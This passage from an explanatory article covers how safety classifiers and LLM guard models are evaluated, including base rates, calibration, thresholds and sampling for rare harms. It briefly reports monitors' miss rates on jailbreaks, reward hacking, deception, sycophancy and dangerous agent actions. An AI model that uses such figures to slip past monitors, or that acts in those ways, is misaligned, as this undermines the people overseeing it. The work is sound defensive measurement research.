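A single test can have the same problem if it mixes common and rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagined 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the common ones, and its average Brier score is 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but lowers the score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15, for a better average of about 0.1. A developer who pools common harms with very rare ones could likewise choose the classifier that is worse at detecting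 the rare ones. Scoring each kind of harm separately would prevent this.

### The same classifier on different chemistry questions

Recalculating precision for a different base rate assumes that p(f|x) stays fixed, so that harmful and benign cases each receive the same mix of scores as in the test. But base rates usually differ between companies because their users differ, and different users also ask different harmless questions, which can change the mix of scores for benign cases.

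Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much this can matter. They trained classifiers for Anthropic to block information about chemical weapons, then ran them on several kinds of ordinary material:

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations with Claude | 0.38% more than the model refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
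| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% more than the model refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

The false-positive rate on GPQA is 17 times the rate on MMLU, although both sets consist of harmless chemistry questions. If the detection rate stayed the same, moving from MMLU to GPQA questions would reduce the odds that a flag is correct as much as making harm 17 times rarer. A company that served research chemists and relied on the 0.38% figure would badly underestimate how often it blocked them.

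Sharma and colleagues suggested that the classifiers didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to tell what was dangerous. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions at the same detection rate, so part of the difference may disappear as classifiers improve.

The monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code also had very different error rates on other parts of their benchmark:

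| Type of case | Missed | False alarms | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0% | 3% | 97% | 25% |
| Answers to harmful requests | 27% | 39% | 65% | 1.9% |
| Answers that follow a misleading hint | 57% | 2% | 96% | 18% |
| Code that exploits loopholes in the grading | 86% | 6% | 70% | 2.3% |

When benign traffic includes several types of case, the overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates for each type, weighted by that type's share of the traffic. If half the benign cases were secure programs and half were acceptable answers to harmful requests, the monitor would flag 21% of them. If insecure code were the only misbehaviour and made up 1% of all cases, the monitor's precision would then be 4.6% instead of 25%.

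The benchmark's pairing may also make false alarms look more common than they would be in practice. The benign cases in the second row are responses to harmful requests, so the 39% is a poor guide to how often the monitor would flag ordinary content such as a recipe.

Detection rates and false-positive rates can also change separately. Axelsson reviewed a large test of intrusion detectors done for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on types of attack that were new to the detectors, but false-positive rates did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the testers had introduced new attacks but kept the same harmless traffic.

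### Rare diseases and borderline cases

Doctors face the same question when they move a test from a hospital to a general practice, where fewer patients have the disease. In their terms, sensitivity is the true-positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes both as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, and leaves out the exceptions as an advanced topic.

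Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, argued that the exceptions are common. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre, but each measurement contains some error, so a patient whose true value is 7.1 may easily test negative, whereas one whose true value is 12 almost certainly won't.

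The researchers simulated such a test and made the disease rarer by lowering the average value in the population. A larger share of the remaining patients then had values just above the limit, so sensitivity fell, while a larger share of healthy people had values far below it, so specificity rose. Across the simulated range, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

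Real tests show a similar but less regular effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. About a third of these found a significant association between disease prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

Harmful requests also vary by degree, from a careless question about a dangerous chemical to a plan for an attack. If a new setting has fewer harmful requests and most of them are borderline, a classifier will probably miss a larger share of them than in the test. It may also raise fewer false alarms if the benign requests are more clearly harmless. The chemistry results show that error rates depend on the mix of cases, but not that safety classifiers follow the medical pattern when harm becomes rarer.

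The choice of test cases can matter even if the base rate is known exactly. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor wants to test patients for bacterial infections, which 10% of them have. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. At those rates, 78% of the doctor's positive results would be correct. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At those rates, only 50% would be correct.

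A benchmark that contrasts blatant requests for weapons with everyday conversation resembles the first study and will tend to make a classifier look better than it is. AutoMonitor-Bench has the opposite design, with benign cases that closely resemble the harmful ones.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which treat all kinds of harm as equally common. The paper proposed multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse each kind of harmful request by that kind's share of real requests.

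They illustrated this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, taking refusal rates from a benchmark and the shares from WildChat:

| | Not refused | Share of real requests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | about 7 in 100,000 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of about two, but the estimated number of failures in real use differs by a factor of about six. For a classifier, the corresponding product is the miss rate times the base rate, which gives the share of all traffic that is both harmful and unflagged. This share is one cell of the joint distribution. The method doesn't count false alarms, which require a separate calculation with the false-positive rate.

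The product is accurate only if the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's. The rates can differ because the same category can contain both a teenager's plea for help and a carefully written attempt to get around the model's refusals. Yu and colleagues recommend treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do.

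Weighting by exposure also changes what the figure measures. In another example, the researchers estimated how often chatbots give inadequate responses to US teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. But the researchers estimated about 14 times as much potential harm for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assigned it 59% of use and Claude 3%. The harm estimate helps a health agency decide where to act first, but it is not evidence that one model responds better than the other.

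### Checking the figures in a new setting

According to the medical guidance in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a test's sensitivity and specificity do not change with the frequency of a disease if the settings, populations and reference standard are similar. The reference standard is the method for deciding who has the disease. For a safety classifier, it is the definition of a harmful case, so a company with a stricter definition than the one used in a published evaluation can't assume that the published error rates apply.

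If the definition stays the same, the figures carry over as follows:

| Figure | When only the base rate changes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Stays the same | Same mix of harmful cases |
| False-positive rate | Stays the same | Same mix of benign cases |
| Likelihood ratios, ROC curve, AUROC | Stay the same | Both |
| Precision, F1, flag rate, Brier score, probability of harm at each score | Need recalculating | Both |

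The joint distribution from a balanced test carries over only after a company rescales the harmful and benign columns to match its own base rate. The company can calculate precision at one fixed threshold from just the two error rates and the base rate. The full table also allows it to choose a new threshold, which it will often need to do when harm is rarer.

The false-positive rate is fairly easy to check when harm is rare, because it is close to the share of exchanges flagged in a random sample of the company's own traffic. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the three-score classifier should give 0.41% of exchanges a score of 0.9.

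Suppose it gives that score to 2% instead. Harm may be more common than the company thought. If p(f|x) is unchanged, the base rate must be 2.7%, and about 80% of the flagged exchanges are harmful. Alternatively, the company's benign exchanges may look more suspicious than those in the test. If the base rate is still one in 10,000 and the classifier still catches 60% of harmful exchanges, only 0.3% of flagged exchanges are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen flagged exchanges will find about 80 harmful ones in the first case and probably none in the second.

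The true-positive rate is harder to check, because the harmful exchanges that the classifier misses are hidden among the unflagged ones. With the threshold at 0.9 and a base rate of one in 10,000, only about one unflagged exchange in 25,000 is harmful. It is more practical to write harmful requests like those the new users might send and measure how many the classifier catches. If developers publish detection rates for each kind of harm and false-positive rates for each kind of benign traffic, a company can also weight these rates by its own mix of cases.

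## Does calibration matter if the threshold can be refitted?

Recalibrating the three-score classifier improved its Brier score but didn't change the order of the exchanges, so a company that flags the top group flags the same 100 exchanges either way. Sceptics therefore see little value in calibration. They argue that if a classifier ranks cases well, a company can label a few cases from its own traffic, choose the threshold that works best on them and ignore what the scores are supposed to mean. A company that sets its threshold by flag rate doesn't need the labels.

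Defenders of calibration answer that companies use scores for more than a single yes-or-no decision, and that some of these uses go wrong if a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm.

### Uses that depend on the size of a score

A company that flags whenever the probability of harm exceeds C / L can find a good threshold by trial and error if all harms cost about the same, but they usually don't. If a flag costs $5, an exchange with a 1% chance of harm is worth flagging when the harm would cost $1,000 but not when it would cost $100. A single threshold can't work for both cases, so the company needs either a probability for each exchange or a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

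Combining detectors is even harder without calibration. Suppose 1% of exchanges are harmful, and two calibrated detectors each give an exchange a 10% chance of harm. Each score then has a likelihood ratio of 11. If the two scores are independent among harmful exchanges and among benign ones, the odds of harm are 1 to 99 multiplied by 11 twice, or 121 to 99, which is a probability of 55%. If both detectors instead score the exchange 0.3 when each score should be 0.1, as the three-score classifier does, the same calculation gives 95%, because the errors in the two likelihood ratios multiply. Detectors that read the same text are seldom independent, so even calibrated scores need care when combined.

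A company may also want to block what is almost certainly harmful, allow what is almost certainly harmless and send the rest to a reviewer. This works only if the classifier gives middle scores to the cases it often gets wrong.

Sceptics can answer each of these points. A company can fit one threshold per kind of harm, fit a model that combines its detectors, and use its own records to find which scores go with frequent errors. But each of these fixes takes more labels than fitting one threshold. How much calibration matters then depends on how wrong the scores are in practice and how easily the company can correct them.

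### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Guard models are language models that label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates nine of them on twelve public datasets. A guard model gives its verdict as a word, so the researchers calculated a probability from how strongly it favoured "safe" or "unsafe". They then sorted the verdicts into 15 bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

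The guard models' average error on prompts ranged from 14.4 percentage points, for WildGuard, to 28.5. On answers, it ranged from 11.4 points, for MD-Judge, to 28.0. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence but were wrong far more often than that confidence implies.

The error also varied widely between datasets. Meta's original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0 points on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1 points on prompts from HarmBench. All 239 HarmBench prompts in the test were harmful, so every "safe" verdict was wrong. The 68.1-point error therefore reflects missed prompts as much as badly scaled scores.

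WildGuard's results on jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get around a model's refusals, show why a sceptic might not care about calibration. The classifier had an F1 of 0.93 and a calibration error of 34.9 points, so a company could rely on its verdicts on these prompts but not on its probabilities.

Part of the problem is that guard models respond to the user's prompt when they should be judging the answer. Liu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify an answer that was just a single space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. The model's average probability of "safe" was 63% when the prompt was safe and 16% when the prompt was unsafe.

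### Correcting the scores after training

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that don't require retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5.
- Contextual calibration gives the guard model a meaningless input, such as a space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as a bias to remove.
- Batch calibration treats the average prediction over a batch of real cases as the bias.

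With only two labels, none of these changes the order of the cases. Contextual and batch calibration multiply all the odds by the same number, which has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold. The results, in percentage points of average calibration error, were mixed:

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
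| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, answers | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge, answers | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Batch calibration fails badly when most or all of a dataset belongs to one class. On a set of 100 prompts, all harmful, WildGuard's average probability of harm was rightly high. Batch calibration corrected this average as if it were bias, which raised the error from 4.4 points to 25.2.

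The researchers fitted each temperature on one dataset of 450 prompts and applied it to all the others, which may be why it helped so little. When they used 100 examples from the same collection as the test, the error fell further. This weakens the case for calibration somewhat, because a company that has to label local cases to make the scores trustworthy could use those labels to set a threshold.

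### Guard models with better probabilities

A developer can also design a guard model to produce better probabilities from the start. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely they are, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Converting this into a probability assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, so a company whose traffic is 1% unsafe would have to divide the odds by 99.

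The researchers compared it with twelve other guard models, including these:

| Guard model | Area under the precision–recall curve | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.0875 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.1384 | 0.113 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.1091 | 0.104 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 0.0951 | 0.098 |

Qwen3Guard ranked cases best but was the worst calibrated of these four. It also made considerably more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard. A company that sends only doubtful cases to reviewers would never check those errors. But LLaDA-Guard's calibration error ranged from 0.019 on one dataset to 0.160 on another, so a company can't assume that the average applies to its own traffic.

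Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, ProbGuard, to forecast harm before an answer is complete. They stopped a language model after its first few tokens, let it finish the answer in 16 different ways and used another model to judge each version. The training target was the share of versions judged unsafe, so 4 out of 16 gave a target of 0.25. ProbGuard learned to predict this share from the probabilities the language model gave its most likely tokens.

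The researchers tested ProbGuard on nine combinations of language model and dataset. It had the lowest Brier score on all nine and the lowest calibration error on eight, and on average its calibration error was 72% below that of the best alternative. But the comparison favours ProbGuard, because it was the only method trained to predict these shares and the same judge model produced the targets for training and testing.

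A test of ProbGuard and other guard models on jailbreak attacks gives some support to the view that calibration matters little if the threshold can be refitted. The researchers set each model's threshold to give the best F1 on separate examples, then let the model read the first ten tokens of each answer. ProbGuard let through 0.75% of attacks, compared with about 46% without any defence. Llama Guard 3 came second at 2.4%, although its calibration error on the dataset used to set the thresholds was 0.42. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard had an error of only 0.10 on that dataset but let through 9.4% of attacks. These figures don't include harmless answers, so Llama Guard 3 may have done better than Qwen3Guard partly by flagging more of them.

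### Jev on 44 benchmarks

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on refitting. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words, and its developer, TypeSafe, trained it to be calibrated. Guo, Deng and colleagues tested it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of alignment failure, such as sycophancy, deception, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document or tool output) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded). The 7,193 cases came from five small language models.

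For most benchmarks, the score was the probability of "yes" to a standard question, "Does response exhibit" followed by a short description of the failure. The median AUROC was 0.886 on the 31 benchmarks that used this question and had enough cases with and without the failure. More specific questions raised AUROC by a median of only 0.006. On a set of answers to harmful requests, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the benchmark's own automatic judge did. One pass over 19 benchmarks cost $0.30 with Jev, compared with $18.96 with the usual judges.

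Jev's calibration looked excellent when Guo and colleagues pooled the cases from all 31 benchmarks, with an expected calibration error of 0.047. But when they measured each benchmark separately, the median error was 0.168. Small samples explain part of the increase. To find out how much, the researchers kept Jev's scores and drew each outcome at random, using the score as the probability. The scores were perfectly calibrated for these simulated outcomes, yet the median error was still 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the real error was larger than in 95% of the simulations.

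Pooling benchmarks hides calibration errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.3 to all 100 cases in each of two benchmarks, and 50 cases are positive in the first and 10 in the second. The scores are 0.2 too low on the first benchmark and 0.2 too high on the second. But 60 of the 200 pooled cases are positive, which is 30%, so the pooled calibration error is zero. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calls this kind of cancellation the worst failure mode for safety, because a system can look calibrated overall and still be unreliable when its scores indicate certainty.

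Similarly, Jev's average score typically missed a benchmark's base rate by 0.125, too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. The largest miss was on social bias, where about 90% of the cases were positive but Jev's average score was 0.35. Monitoring one kind of failure in one product is like running Jev on a single benchmark, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to what a company doing this would see.

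### Why a correction without labels failed

If the scores are wrong mainly because the base rate differs, estimating the new base rate and adjusting the odds should correct them. Guo and colleagues tried a standard method from 2002 that does this without labels. It starts with an assumed base rate, takes the average score as a new estimate, adjusts all the scores to match, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The method lowered the median F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the starting base rate.

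The method works only if the scores were calibrated at the starting base rate. Suppose that half the cases in a benchmark are positive, and that a classifier gives 0.3 to every positive case and 0.1 to every negative one. The ranking is perfect, and any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would make no errors. But the average score is 0.2, so the method, starting from 50%, estimates that only 20% of cases are positive. It then divides each case's odds by four, which lowers the scores to about 0.10 and 0.03. Their average is 0.06, so the next estimate is 6%, and the estimates keep falling towards zero. Someone has to check the outcomes to find out that the original scores were too low, because the scores alone can't show it.

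### What ten labels can do

Guo and colleagues then labelled ten random cases from each benchmark, chose the threshold with the best F1 on those cases and tested it on the rest. The median F1 rose from 0.706 to 0.793. It was 0.797 with 20 labels and 0.849 with the best possible threshold. On one benchmark of attempts to hijack a model's instructions, Jev had an AUROC of 0.953 but an F1 of only 0.095, because it rarely gave a score above 0.5. Fitting the threshold on half the cases at a time raised the F1 to 0.928.

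This is strong support for the sceptics, but the benefit depended on where the benchmark's own labels came from:

| Source of the benchmark's labels | Benchmarks | Median F1 at 0.5 | Median F1 after ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| Language-model judge | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| Fixed rule, not validated | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 |
| Known to be defective | 3 | 0.640 | 0.827 |

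Labels count as validated if they follow from a known correct answer or if someone has measured how well the scorer agrees with people. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, refitting typically lowered F1 by 0.025. A threshold chosen from only ten cases can be worse than the default. On the three benchmarks with defective labels, flagging everything has a median F1 of 0.826, so the fitted thresholds achieved practically nothing.

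A new threshold also can't help if the labels don't measure the behaviour the classifier is meant to detect. On one sycophancy benchmark, the labels recorded whether the model's answer was wrong, not whether the model had given in to the user. Jev's AUROC was 0.540, close to chance, and rose to 0.941 when the researchers told it the correct answer. After they relabelled the cases by whether the model had moved towards the user's view, telling Jev the correct answer lowered the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288.

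Some of the gain in F1 is unrelated to calibration. Flagging one more case with probability p of being positive adds 2p to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to its denominator, so it raises F1 if p is greater than half the current F1. The best threshold for an F1 of 0.849 is therefore about 0.42, not 0.5, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

Ten labels were enough partly because positives were common. Flagging everything had a median F1 of 0.568, which corresponds to a base rate of about 40%, so ten random cases usually included about four positives. At a base rate of 1%, ten random cases have a 90% chance of including no positives. A company can still use benign cases alone to set a threshold by its false-positive rate, but it needs positives to find the threshold with the best F1.

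Jev's scores were more useful for routing. At a threshold of 0.5, the median accuracy was 79%, but it was 93% among the half of cases with scores furthest from 0.5. A company could accept those verdicts and send the other half to a person or a slower judge. This routing failed on social bias, where Jev's average score was furthest from the base rate. The most confident tenth of its verdicts there were all wrong, so reviewers would have spent their time on the wrong cases.

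### What expected calibration error leaves out

Most of these comparisons use expected calibration error, which is a poor measure for rare harms. The three-score classifier has an error of only 0.018:

| Score | Share of exchanges | Gap between score and frequency of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

That would be better than any guard model's average, yet the scores a reviewer would act on are wrong by 20 to 30 percentage points. If the base rate falls to one in 10,000, a score of 0.9 means a 1.5% chance of harm instead of 60%, but the calibration error rises only to 0.021. High scores are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

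Real guard models with similar calibration error can also differ widely on other measures. On ToxicChat, a set of mostly harmless prompts, ShieldGemma 27B and LLaDA-Guard had calibration errors of 0.042 and 0.040 in tests by Lek and colleagues, but their F1 scores were 0.30 and 0.78. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower average calibration error than Qwen3Guard 8B, 0.127 against 0.138, but its log loss was much higher, 1.69 against 0.48. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A harmful case with a score of 0.5 adds 0.7 and one with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9, so a high log loss is a sign of confident mistakes.

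The measured calibration error also depends on how the evaluator divides the scores into bins. If 5% of the cases scored 0.01 are harmful, and so are 5% of those scored 0.09, a bin from 0 to 0.1 with equal numbers of each has an average score of 0.05 and shows no error. Narrower bins would separate the two groups but contain fewer cases, which adds noise. In a bin of 20 cases with a true probability of 0.3, the observed frequency differs from 0.3 by about 0.08 on average by chance. Calibration error uses the absolute size of each gap, so these differences don't cancel out. Two calibration errors are therefore comparable only if the samples are of similar size and the evaluators used the same method. The figures from Liu and colleagues are not comparable with Jev's because they use confidence in the verdict, while Jev's use the probability of failure.

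### Isotonic curves and one-sided tests

An isotonic reliability curve avoids the choice of bins. It assumes only that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. The evaluator sorts the cases by score and, wherever a lower-scoring group has a higher frequency of harm than the group above it, merges the two. For the judge that graded ten transcripts from 0 to 10, this gives four groups:

| Grades | Transcripts | Lies | Estimated chance of a lie |
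|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 6 and 7 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The evaluator can plot these frequencies against the scores to see where the two differ, or use the frequencies as corrected scores. Here they turn grades into probabilities. Temperature scaling couldn't do this without first treating the grades as probabilities. But the 100% comes from only two transcripts. With so few cases, the curve follows chance variation, so an evaluator should fit it on one set of cases and check it on another.

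A company that has to approve or reject a classifier also needs a rule for how much error is acceptable. Valentin proposes pass-fail tests with two changes for safety-critical systems. The tests are one-sided, so a system fails for overconfidence but not for underconfidence. They also allow a tolerance, because with enough data an ordinary test will reject a system for even a tiny error.

Valentin designed the tests for forecasts of quantities such as a temperature or a robot's position, but the same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a company corrects the three-score classifier, which then gives 9,600 new exchanges a score of 0.001. The company should expect about ten of them to be harmful. The classifier fails a one-sided test at the 5% level if 16 or more are harmful. If the company can accept a true rate of up to 0.002, the classifier fails only at 28 or more. Valentin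 suggests tolerances of 0.01 to 0.05, which would be far too loose here, since 0.01 is ten times the score.

Understating the chance of harm is the dangerous error for a safety classifier, but a test that checks only for that error would pass a classifier that gave every exchange a score of 0.9. The company also has to test how well the scores distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones, and if false alarms are a problem, it needs to limit how far the scores can overstate the chance of harm.

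### Which uses need calibration

| Use of the scores | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Comparing how well detectors separate two classes | Ranking |
| Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of cases each day | Ranking |
| Keeping to a fixed false-positive rate | Ranking, and benign cases to set the threshold |
| One decision with the same costs every time | Ranking, and enough labelled cases of both kinds |
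| Sending doubtful cases to people | Ranking, and evidence of which scores go with frequent errors |
| Decisions whose costs differ from case to case | Calibration |
| Combining detectors without labelled examples | Calibration |
| Telling a reviewer how likely harm is | Calibration |

A company that needs calibration needs it more at some scores than at others. Suppose a company should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of harm. The three-score classifier's 0.9 overstates the true 60% chance, but the company is still right to flag those items because 60% is also above the limit. The 0.3 leads it to flag items it shouldn't, because their true chance of harm is only 10%. A company with few labels should therefore use them to check scores close to the limits at which its decisions change.

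## Can the joint distribution be estimated from few failures?

Describing the joint distribution takes many labelled harmful cases, and a company with few labels usually has even fewer of those. Murphy pointed out this weakness of his own framework in 1991. He counted the probabilities an evaluator must estimate to describe a set of forecasts completely, and called that number the dimensionality of the problem.

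### 19 numbers for one classifier, 199 for two

A classifier with ten score bins and a yes-or-no outcome has 20 combinations of score and outcome. The shares of cases in these combinations add up to 1, so 19 numbers determine all 20. One is the base rate, nine give the distribution of scores among benign cases, and nine give the distribution among harmful cases. Benign cases are plentiful, so almost all the difficulty is in estimating the last nine.

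Comparing two classifiers more than doubles the number of probabilities to estimate. If the classifiers have I and J score levels and there are K possible outcomes, each combination of two scores and an outcome has its own probability. These probabilities sum to 1, so IJK − 1 of them must be estimated. With ten score levels each and two outcomes, that is 10 × 10 × 2 − 1 = 199, of which 99 concern harmful cases. A test with 100 harmful cases would have about one case for each of those 99.

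Two separate tables would require only 38 numbers, but they wouldn't show whether the classifiers miss the same requests. Suppose each classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, and a company blocks any request that either one flags. The company will miss 10% of harmful requests if both classifiers miss the same ones, but only 1% if their misses are independent.

The overlap also affects how sure we can be that one classifier is better. Suppose one catches 60 of 100 harmful cases and the other catches 70. If the second caught 12 that the first missed, and the first caught 2 that the second missed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. With 25 and 15 instead, the figure would be about 15%. This comparison uses one threshold per classifier, so it involves only 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7 values to estimate. Wider bins also reduce the number of values to estimate,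 as Brooks and Doswell found with their temperature forecasts, but they hide differences within each bin.

### A million labels for 100 harmful cases

Estimating even a single error rate can require a large sample. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign cases is (1 − r)^n. This equals 5% when r is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no false alarms in n cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 benign cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm among them would raise the bound to 0.08%. The cases have to be independent, so 6,000 turns from 100 long conversations would provide much weaker evidence.

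The same rule applies to misses. To show that a classifier misses less than 1% of harmful requests, a developer needs to test it on about 300 harmful requests and find no misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding even 100 by random sampling would take about a million labels, or about eight years of full-time work at one minute per label.

With 100 harmful cases, a measured true-positive rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in a sample of only 52, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

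The AUROC is a summary score, so it is less noisy than the separate cells. With ten harmful cases and plenty of benign ones, the standard error is about 0.05 for the three-score classifier's AUROC and 0.15 for its true-positive rate at a threshold of 0.9. But a sample of ten harmful cases has a 35% chance of containing no exchanges that score 0.01, in which case the measured AUROC would be at least 0.98 instead of 0.942. Reliable estimates of the AUROC and of the true-positive rate at a fixed threshold therefore also require enough harmful cases.

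### Sampling by outcome

A developer can collect the data with less effort by using the likelihood–base rate factorization, p(f, x) = p(f|x) × p(x). The developer collects harmful and benign cases separately, in whatever numbers are convenient, and measures the distribution of scores in each group. The base rate comes from another source, such as an audit or an assumption.

*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) treats the two columns of the table as separate samples, which works if each is representative of its own population.

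Suppose that a developer tests the three-score classifier on 200 harmful and 5,000 benign exchanges, then wants the results for a million exchanges with a base rate of one in 10,000. These would include 100 harmful exchanges and 999,900 benign ones. Each harmful test case therefore counts as half an exchange, and each benign one as about 200:

| Score | Harmful, in test | Benign, in test | Harmful, per million | Benign, per million | Chance of harm |
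|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 20 | 60 | 4,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 136 | 30 | 27,197 | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 4,844 | 10 | 968,703 | 0.001% |

The developer has used 5,200 labels instead of a million, but the weights magnify sampling error as well as counts. The estimate of 4,000 false alarms per million comes from 20 cases, so the true figure could be between about 2,400 and 6,200, which would put the precision between 1% and 2.4%. Labeling more benign cases would narrow this range with little extra work.

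More cases of either kind would not correct an unrepresentative sample. In Ferro and Stephenson's example, testing rain forecasts for Exeter, England, only on winter days would give a different impression of skill from testing them all year. Similarly, if the developer writes the harmful requests, the test measures the detection rate for requests the developer thought of. The design also doesn't provide the base rate, which has to be assumed, and a tenfold error in it makes the estimated odds of harm ten times too high or too low at every score.

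### Sampling by score

The opposite design uses the calibration–refinement factorization, p(f, x) = p(x|f) × p(f). The company can get p(f) by counting the scores in its logs, so reviewers only need to label a random sample of exchanges from each score level to estimate p(x|f).

Suppose that the logs contain a million exchanges, that 1% of them are harmful, and that reviewers label 500 at each score:

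| Score | Exchanges in the logs | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 500 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 960,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Each labelled exchange in the top row represents 20 in the logs, and each one in the bottom row represents 1,920. With only 1,500 labels, this design estimates the base rate from real traffic about as precisely, on average, as a random sample of 4,800 exchanges.

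Its weakness is the bottom row, which contains 1,000 harmful exchanges. A sample of 500 exchanges from that row will most likely include none of them, so the classifier will appear to catch every harmful exchange at a threshold of 0.3, when it actually catches 90%. If the sample includes one, the estimate falls to 82%. Finding none in 500 is also consistent with a harmful rate of up to 0.6% in that row, or 5,760 exchanges, in which case the classifier would catch only 61%.

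Reviewers can improve the estimate by labelling more low-scoring exchanges. They estimate the base rate most precisely when they divide their labels in proportion to each group's share of traffic multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's rate of harm. Here that puts about 1,030 of the 1,500 labels in the bottom row, where reviewers would still expect to find only one harmful exchange. At a base rate of one in 10,000, they would have to read about 97,000 exchanges from that row to find one. A company that reviews only flagged cases has no labels from the bottom row.

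Sampling by score measures precision and calibration on real traffic but is poor at finding misses. Sampling by outcome can measure the miss rate with a few hundred harmful cases, if those cases resemble the harmful cases in real traffic.

### Why skill scores fall towards zero

According to *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* (Ferro, 2007), scarce events increase sampling variation and push most measures towards trivial values such as 0 or 1. The second problem would remain even with enough data to eliminate sampling variation.

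Part of the fall in scores comes from the base rate. One of Gilbert's measures, now called the threat score, divides the hits by the sum of the hits, misses and false alarms. With the threshold at 0.9, the three-score classifier has a threat score of 60 / 140 = 0.43 at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it has 60 hits, 40 misses and 4,040 false alarms per million exchanges. The threat score falls to 60 / 4,140 = 0.014, although neither error rate has changed.

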